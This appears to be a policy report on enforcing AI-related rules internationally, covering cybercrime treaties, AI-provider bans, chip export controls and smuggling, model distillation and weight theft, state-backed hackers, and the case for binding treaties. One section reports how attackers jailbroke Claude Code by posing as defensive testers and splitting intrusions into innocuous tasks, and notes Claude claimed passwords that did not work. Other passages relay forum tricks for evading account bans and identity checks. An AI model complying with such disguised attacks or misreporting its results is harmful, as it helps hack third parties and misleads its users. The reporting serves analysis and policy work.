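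The malware case also shows how much effort such work takes. Investigators traced money across six countries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Foreign hacker who stole $1.18 million in crypto assets extradited to Korea* (2025), though the eight Korean victims had lost the equivalent of only about $11,000 between them. No police force can do this for every victim, and AI makes it easier to create victims but not to extradite suspects. Police can use AI too. The Seoul force used it to sort through evidence and logs, and says it helped catch all seven suspects within four months. But faster analysis does not help much while investigators wait for a foreign ministry to answer a request.

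### What the cybercrime treaties change

The Budapest Convention deals with part of this delay. About 80 countries belong to it, including the United States and most of Europe, but not China or Russia. Members must be able to order a company to preserve data quickly while a formal request is under way, and must keep a contact point open day and night.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime would extend similar arrangements to more of the world. It covers attacks on computers, such as hacking and ransomware, and some older crimes that computers make easier, such as online fraud and sharing intimate images without consent. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that it also provides for a round-the-clock network of contacts and the fast preservation of digital evidence, because one click can delete it. Getting such evidence from abroad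 by the traditional route can take months or years, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), an opinion article supporting ratification.

The convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. Governments negotiated it for almost five years, the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By early November 2026, 95 states had signed it, but only Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan had ratified it. At three ratifications a year, reaching 40 would take about another twelve years. The pace will probably pick up, since governments often need time to change their laws first. Even Vietnam, which ratified in April, still has to review its criminal code and rules of procedure, according to lawyers quoted in VietnamPlus' *Chống tội phạm mạng xuyên biên giới đòi hỏi sự thấu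 hiểu* (2026).

Governments also disagree about how to run the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks in January failed to settle the rules for the conference of member states. The dispute is mainly about how far outside organisations may take part, and whether anyone may mention the conduct of a particular country. The dispute matters because the treaty will help police obtain private data across borders, and some of the governments that will use it treat criticism as a crime. Outside observers are among the few people likely to point out abuses.

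Neither treaty would force China to hand over a suspect in the bank case. Both let a country refuse to extradite its own citizens, provided it submits the case to its own prosecutors if asked. Those prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is too weak. The treaties mainly give governments that already want to cooperate a quick way to do it, so they help least when a government has decided not to pursue its hackers.

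### The businesses criminals depend on

A gang needs models, servers, software and a way to get paid, and it gets most of these from ordinary businesses. Those businesses can close an account in minutes, without knowing the customer's real name or waiting for an extradition.

AI providers are the newest of these chokepoints. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel told Axios in mid-2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take expertise and computing power to run. As long as that is true, a few American companies can see a large share of criminal use of AI. Users of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied widely believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one warned others to treat every conversation with a chatbot as an interview at a police station.

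But a banned customer can come back. One forum seller offered Google accounts, each with a $250-a-month AI subscription, for $80. Another post explained how to get a free subscription with a fake Indian student card. The attacker in the Korean bank case used models from at least three companies, so a ban by any one of them would have been little more than a nuisance. Safeguards rarely flagged the hacker in Uren's example, which suggests that many offenders are never banned.

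Dupont and colleagues think regulators should encourage or compel AI companies to monitor for misuse and share what they find with governments and with one another. Sharing would be the more valuable part, since a criminal expelled by one company would then have trouble opening an account with another. But it would also spread one company's mistaken suspicions about customers to other companies and perhaps to a government. Compulsory identity checks might help with throwaway accounts, but Rapid7 found criminals selling deepfake services designed to defeat such checks.

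Software is harder to withdraw than an account. ARTEX's developer took down the original code in October because it was being misused. By then others had copied it, and the copies still circulate, along with a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Servers are easier to cut off than software but harder than accounts. An honest hosting company will usually disconnect a customer who attacks banks, but some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints, and governments have had to sanction them. If an attacker spreads traffic over 12 countries, investigators also have to deal with 12 legal systems.

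Payment may be the best of these chokepoints, because criminals eventually want money they can spend. In the malware case, investigators traced the stolen cryptocurrency partly through Korean exchanges, which must identify their customers. A criminal can replace a model in an afternoon, but a new route for laundering money takes longer to set up and usually requires trusting someone. Criminals who sell stolen data for cryptocurrency and spend the proceeds among themselves can avoid the exchanges for a while, though probably not with large sums.

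### The European ban on nudification apps

A nudification app uses an ordinary photograph of a person, usually a woman or girl, to generate a nude image of them. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell them, put them into service or use them in the EU. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

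The people who make such apps are often anonymous and outside Europe, and fines have little effect on companies that nobody can find. On the first day of the ban, the Commission therefore sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find the apps. It asked whether they had assessed the risks, including the risk of encouraging violence against women, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

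It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to reduce the risks their services create and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The AI Act makes the app illegal, so a store can no longer argue that it is offering a lawful product that some people abuse. The Digital Services Act then makes the store responsible for how it deals with illegal products. A request for information doesn't mean that the Commission has found a breach, but Apple and Google have much more to lose than the author of an undressing app.

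The ban will work less well away from the stores. Anyone can reach a website through a link in a private chat, or run an open image model at home with a decent graphics card. The AI Act also generally doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is a matter for criminal law. A separate European directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to comply. National authorities have been slow to organise themselves for the AI Act in general, and the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until the Commission finishes them, stores have to guess how to treat a general photo editor that can also remove clothes.

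The law still seems sensible. Many users of these apps are probably casual and would not install a model themselves, and the law will make the apps harder for them to find. Nobody has a legitimate need to undress strangers in images, so nothing of value is lost when a store removes such an app. The same approach would work badly for hacking tools, because every removal would also take a tool away from people who test banks' defences.

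### What takedowns achieve

When police cannot arrest a gang, they can seize its equipment. The largest such effort is Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates against the malware that ransomware gangs use to first get into a network. Police took down more than 100 servers in May 2024, about 300 in May 2025 and more than 1,000 in November 2025. They made only four arrests in the first round and one in the last.

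Some of the targets came back. Bumblebee, a program hit in the first round, reappeared about five months later. DanaBot, hit in the second round, returned after six months, according to the security company Zscaler. The ransomware gang LockBit opened a new website less than a week after British and American police seized its old one in February 2024.

The takedowns were more effective than those returns suggest. LockBit had made its money by renting its software to other criminals. Police used its seized website to announce that they had the gang's internal records, and many of those customers switched to other suppliers. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, to roughly $814 million, and cited police action as one reason. DanaBot's six months offline also spared people it would have robbed in that time.

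Criminal AI services should be vulnerable to the same treatment, since buyers already suspect that many of them are frauds. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police add to this distrust by discrediting well-known sellers and flooding the forums with fake products, though police would have to avoid advertising the real ones. The WormGPT name stayed in use for three years after the original closed, which suggests that buyers are easily fooled and that closing a product does not end the demand.

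Takedowns work best against services that need central servers. Every user of ARTEX can run a separate copy with a model of their choice, so police cannot shut it down by seizing one server. If gangs move from rented services to their own copies of open-weight models, takedowns will become much less effective.

### Terrorism and biology

Terrorists who want a biological weapon are a smaller and more frightening group, and there is much less evidence about them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993 it used a harmless vaccine strain. People who think AI makes little difference say such groups fail in the laboratory, where written instructions are of limited use. People who worry more say an AI assistant that can analyze a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong is much more useful than written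 instructions.

The research organisation Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that used harmless substitutes and together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. Some participants had AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the other group.

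That is about four of 77 people against five of 76, far too few to show that AI makes no difference. By a rough calculation, AI could still have raised the completion rate by six percentage points, nearly doubling it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into virologists in a few weeks. It doesn't exclude a moderate benefit, and it has little bearing on a group that already includes a biologist.

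The models have also improved a great deal since then. No comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published, so the best evidence is more than a year out of date. Such trials take months to organise, run and write up, so they will always describe models that people have stopped using. A regulator that wanted current results would have to pay for a standing programme, with new volunteers for each generation of models.

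The law can act against terrorists without knowing which AI model they used. Preparing a biological weapon is a serious crime almost everywhere, partly because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. But prosecution after an attack can't undo the harm, so controls on DNA orders matter more. Someone who wants to build a virus normally has to order DNA from one of a few well-known companies, which want to stay in business. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify customers' identities. These checks work equally well whether the instructions came from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a textbook.

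A determined buyer of synthetic DNA can look for a supplier that does not screen orders, or split an order between several that do. A law can make screening compulsory and require suppliers to compare orders to catch split ones, but only for suppliers in its own territory. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers issued an update, but it still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

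## States that stay outside the rules

A government that rejects foreign AI rules has more options than a criminal gang. It can spend billions of dollars, give orders to its own companies and protect its hackers from extradition. It can get frontier capability by buying or smuggling chips to train its own models, renting computing power abroad, stealing a foreign model's weights, training its own model on a foreign model's answers, or downloading an open-weight model.

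China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all reject American limits on their access to AI, but they have little else in common on AI. China has enforced its own rules on generative AI since 2023, and its companies build some of the world's best models. A Chinese company that buys a restricted chip may break American law without breaking Chinese law. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developers near the frontier, so they mostly use models built elsewhere.

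### What Russia, Iran and North Korea use

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program that it linked with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. The program sent requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on Hugging Face's servers, so the hackers didn't need a Russian model or smuggled chips. The model returned commands for collecting files from the victim's computer.

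Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini chatbot more than any other government-backed hackers it had identified. That August, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, earning foreign currency for the regime. Some of these workers seemed unable to write code or professional English without Claude. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, but the uses are modest and easy to believe.

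Chip restrictions do little to stop states outside the rules from running AI models. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within five months. Servers of that type usually hold eight AI chips each, so the shipments would contain almost 9,000. That is enough to run more than 100 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips per copy. Training a frontier model takes far more chips, so the controls matter most for China.

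### How chip licensing works

American export controls on chips are the main attempt to enforce limits on AI abroad. Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and the controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, if a chip exceeds set performance levels and is going to a restricted country or company. The rule also applies to companies that have their headquarters in a restricted country but operate elsewhere, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

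The controls on China began in October 2022. BIS tightened them a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. It now reviews licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The US government takes 25 per cent of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

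Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent could receive 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both companies as linked to the Chinese military.

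Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The released records mark the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China, less than 5 per cent of the approved total. American conditions are part of the reason, but Beijing also tries to help Huawei by discouraging companies from buying American chips, though it has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

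### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites another estimate without a range. The Institute for Progress, also in Washington, assumed that smugglers would take 4 per cent of planned American production in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

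| Source | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | over 450,000 chips | none given |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, reported by Expansión | 2026 | 276,000 chips (an assumption) | none given |

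Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The low end of its range is the best supported because it rests on individual cases. The central estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. By either estimate, smugglers have delivered far more computing power than has arrived under the new licences.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices often record the same goods differently, so trade statistics are only a rough check. Public records show very little of the trade in restricted chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced such chips to Chinese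 universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and companies with opaque ownership, but found only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026.

The largest American prosecution began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. These are still allegations. Grunewald points out that the servers, which reportedly went to a company in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a smaller case in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. The department said their scheme had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

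The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in late November, since officials can cut off supplies much faster than they can prove a crime.

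### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. The Institute for Progress expects China's rented foreign computing power to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Rented power would then rise from about 22 to 32 per cent of China's total computing power.

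BIS restricted remote access to US AI chips abroad on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide companies from restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, and the restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Data centres that already exceed the limit for such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also began to require licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

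At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore makes frontier training impractical but leaves plenty of computing power to run a model or plan an attack. A company might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would work for customer service or small experiments but much less well for a single large training run.

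The rule may also face a legal challenge, since a data centre could argue that BIS has claimed a power Congress never granted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that it had backed a bill to give it authority over that service.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS used the same rule to remove an export control on the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had written that control in January 2025, but nobody enforced it. American export law now treats the chips as more sensitive than the models trained on them.

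### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was law yet.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chip-making equipment and then apply American controls to their companies. This matters to ASML in the Netherlands, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains.

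The Chip Security Act would target smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The check can show that a chip has left Malaysia but not who is renting it, and it does little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

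Inspections could fill some of the gaps, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training, but this point is sound. The March version also gave the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking until recently. On 30 November it said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

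### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers have treated the chip shortage as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión.

Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't yet replace Nvidia. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations found that the company would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. This is partly because limits on chip-making equipment have made it hard for Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, to move to more advanced production.

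SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, is more impressed by China's progress. It thinks SMIC could make enough silicon for Huawei's AI chips to meet large domestic demand. But a finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck. Huawei now says a new training chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Chinese companies appear to have narrowed the gap in models more than the gap in hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the computing power should be about two and a half years behind. The comparison is crude, because no American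 company can use the whole country's chips. Still, Chinese developers are clearly making up much of the difference through means such as efficient engineering, published research and distillation.

The controls have probably limited how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve, without pushing the best companies far behind. Nobody knows how large the lag would be without them. Controls that worked fully would hurt Chinese companies more. The institute calculates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have gained 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026.

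Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market to improve in. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against US export controls. But Beijing already protects Huawei by discouraging purchases of American chips, so selling more of them might not weaken Huawei much. The US administration has not settled on a policy, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts a middle path between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing the controls.

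### Distillation and stolen weights

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek the same month. Both companies relied on their own records, and both would benefit if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. The US government has since accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively and maliciously. China denies this.

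The closest thing to a finding comes from DeepSeek itself. In material published with a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its training data contained many of them. This confirms some indirect copying but doesn't settle whether any was intentional.

Distillation cannot replace chips. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used in the first stage of training its V3 model. But a small set of good examples can teach a model a specific skill late in training, such as planning a long programming task. Providers have little legal recourse, because although distillation usually breaks their terms of service, it may not be a crime, and an American company would struggle to enforce a contract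 against someone in China using a false name.

Stolen weights would be worth much more, because the thief would get the whole model without paying to train it. There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. Weights have leaked in other ways, as in 2023, when somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with researchers.

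The best-documented theft concerns hardware. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with companies in China, he had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them. No theft of model weights is known, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a spy would keep quiet and a developer might never notice.

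### How Anthropic traced an espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Over the next ten days its staff mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified victims. In November the company attributed the campaign, with "high confidence", to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Some of the passwords Claude claimed to have found did not work.

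An AI provider can often link accounts through payments, internet addresses and similar requests. Investigators compare the account users' tools, targets and working hours with those of known groups to work out who they are. Linking a group to a government takes a further inference, often based on who would want the stolen information or on secret intelligence. Anthropic did not publish the evidence for that step, and independent security researchers criticised the omission. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

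A company can ban a customer on suspicion, and a government can accuse another government based on an intelligence assessment. But a prosecutor needs evidence against a named person that a court will accept, and revealing that evidence may teach the attackers how to avoid detection. No public charges appear to have followed the GTG-1002 report. Even if they had, China would be unlikely to extradite or prosecute people for work they did on its behalf.

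Anthropic's bans stopped those accounts, but attackers can use another company's model. Vapor Panda, for example, relied mostly on DeepSeek's.

### Governments that hire or shelter criminals

Many of these hackers are not officials. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, along with two police officers. The prosecutors allege that i-Soon billed security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and that it also hacked some victims on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy the results.

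Russia seems to protect some criminal hackers in return for favours. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had asked the ransomware gang Evil Corp to carry out attacks and espionage against NATO countries. The gang leader's father-in-law, a former security official, had helped to shield its members.

Iranian hackers have used skills from government work for private profit. The FBI reported in 2024 that one group sold ransomware gangs access to American networks for a share of the ransom, probably without official approval. North Korea's government commits such crimes itself. American prosecutors say its military hackers extorted hospitals and spent the money on espionage.

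It is hard to hold a government responsible for a criminal gang it merely tolerates. Under international law, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerating the group is a lesser failing and harder to prove, so a government can benefit from criminals and plausibly deny that they work for it.

### What can be denied and what can only be punished

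| Tool | What it can deny | Where it only punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licensing | New chips for large training runs | Smuggling that has already succeeded |
| Sanctions and trade blacklists | Supplies and payments from companies that fear American law | Hackers with no money or business abroad |
| Indictments | Safe travel to countries that extradite | Suspects who stay at home |
| Security duties on developers | Closed weights, and some distillation | Careless developers, never the thief |

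Sanctions work best against people who need something from abroad. After the US Treasury sanctioned the ransomware gang Evil Corp in 2019, American victims could no longer legally pay its ransoms, and the gang kept renaming its ransomware to hide its involvement. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions when, according to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Further sanctions can make stolen money harder to spend, but the regime has little legitimate trade left to lose.

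Indictments occasionally lead to an arrest. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei when he arrived in Milan. American prosecutors accuse him of hacking for Chinese state security. Evidence published in an indictment can also help other countries and companies defend themselves, but the indictment doesn't take any chips or models away from the government that employed the hacker.

Security duties apply before a theft and don't depend on identifying the attacker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and Article 55 of the European AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Neither law sets a detailed standard for resisting a foreign intelligence service. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that companies could not yet withstand the highest-priority operations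 of the most capable states. It expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. A law could require this level of protection before a developer trains a model worth stealing.

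## The arguments for and against binding international standards

A binding international standard would be a duty that governments accept for themselves, such as testing every frontier model before release or keeping training runs below a fixed size, with consequences for those that break it. This differs from chip licences and sanctions, which one government imposes on another. No such standard exists for frontier AI. Supporters and opponents of one mostly argue from the same few treaties on weapons and the atmosphere.

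### Why a state might bind itself

A developer that restrains itself is at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't, as Anthropic argued in February when it dropped its pledge to pause training. Congress could bind every American developer, but not Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. An agreement between the United States and China could hold both countries to common rules, as a statute does for companies.

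Harm also crosses borders. Whoever attacked South Korea's banks in the autumn worked through relays in 12 countries, and an engineered virus would spread from country to country. A government that lets its developers skip a safety test saves them time, but people abroad bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. If each government counts only the damage at home, all of them will demand less care than they would if they decided together.

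One permissive country can also undo the caution of others. Open weights are the clearest case, since an American ban on publishing them would leave the leading Chinese models free to download. The argument is weaker for training, because a company can't easily move a frontier training run to a small, lenient country. It needs tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and engineers willing to live there. An agreement on training would therefore need only the few countries with enough chips, at least until better algorithms let many more countries train such models.

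### The temptation to race

A simple model shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore gains one point by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

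A binding agreement adds a penalty for racing. Suppose others detect a breach with probability p and then impose a penalty worth F points. Racing now brings A an average of 4 − pF if B complies and 2 − pF if B doesn't, so holding back is better in both cases if pF exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is one in two, any penalty above 2 is enough. If it is one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 20, which is five times the best result in the table, and few governments would believe such a threat.

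No world police force can collect F, so the penalty might be a loss of trade or chips, or just the other side's return to racing. A return to racing can be enough to deter cheating if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose B holds back until A cheats, then races every year after that. A gains one point in the year it cheats, then loses a point in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. A does better to comply if it values a point next year at more than half a point now, provided that B notices the cheating within the year.

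The model assumes that inspectors never accuse a compliant state. If they do so with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats but wrongly accuse 40 per cent of compliant states, the penalty must exceed 5, three times the threshold without false accusations. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a government may want to comply while one of its companies or ministries cheats. Finally, it allows only two choices, whereas a state could obey a limit on data centres and put its effort into better algorithms.

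A bigger problem is that the model takes the payoffs as given, when people disagree about them. Someone who expects a race to end in disaster for both sides would replace the two 2s with 0. A state would then do better to hold back if the other raced, though it would still prefer to race alone. Someone who thinks a runaway AI would harm even the country that built it would also lower the 4, perhaps to 2. Holding back is then always the better choice, and no treaty is necessary. Convincing evidence about loss of control could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

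### If one breach wins everything

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side in talks with China on AI, would give racing alone a much higher payoff than the table does. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, pF has to exceed 7 to deter a state whose rival complies. If the winner becomes too powerful to punish, F is close to zero whatever the treaty provides. Recursive self-improvement makes this worry more serious, since a secret lead of a few months might be enough to make a state that powerful.

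The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. The convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records, while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. For most of that time, the probability of detection and the expected penalty were both close to zero.

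Biological weapons research uses much the same people and equipment as vaccine research, and a dangerous improvement in AI training can similarly look much like a harmless one. Frontier training is easier to find than a fermenter, which fits in an ordinary building, because it takes data centres that draw as much power as a city. Checking what runs inside those data centres is harder than finding them. The Soviet Union gained nothing by cheating on the ban on biological weapons, but that offers little reassurance about AI, because biological weapons were never likely to decide a contest between nuclear powers.

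Supporters of a treaty have an argument stronger than any precedent, which is that a limit set well below the dangerous level would give others time to notice a breach before the cheat gained from it. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so the limit would have to fall over time. Without a treaty, a rival can also win, and can do so openly and with more chips than a cheat could under one. This comparison is less persuasive to the state that is ahead, because it would be giving up a race it expects to win. The table doesn't show this difference because it gives both sides the same payoffs.

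### Rules that preserve their authors' mistakes

A treaty written in 2023 would probably have relied on a compute threshold. Once dozens of parliaments had ratified the treaty, that threshold would be much harder to correct than California's or Europe's, which are already becoming outdated.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a good way of updating binding rules. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without a new round of ratification. The original text only required members to halve their use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also update it without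 a new treaty. After somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, they added Novichoks to the list of the most restricted substances. The change took effect 27 months after the attack, which is slow for AI but far quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

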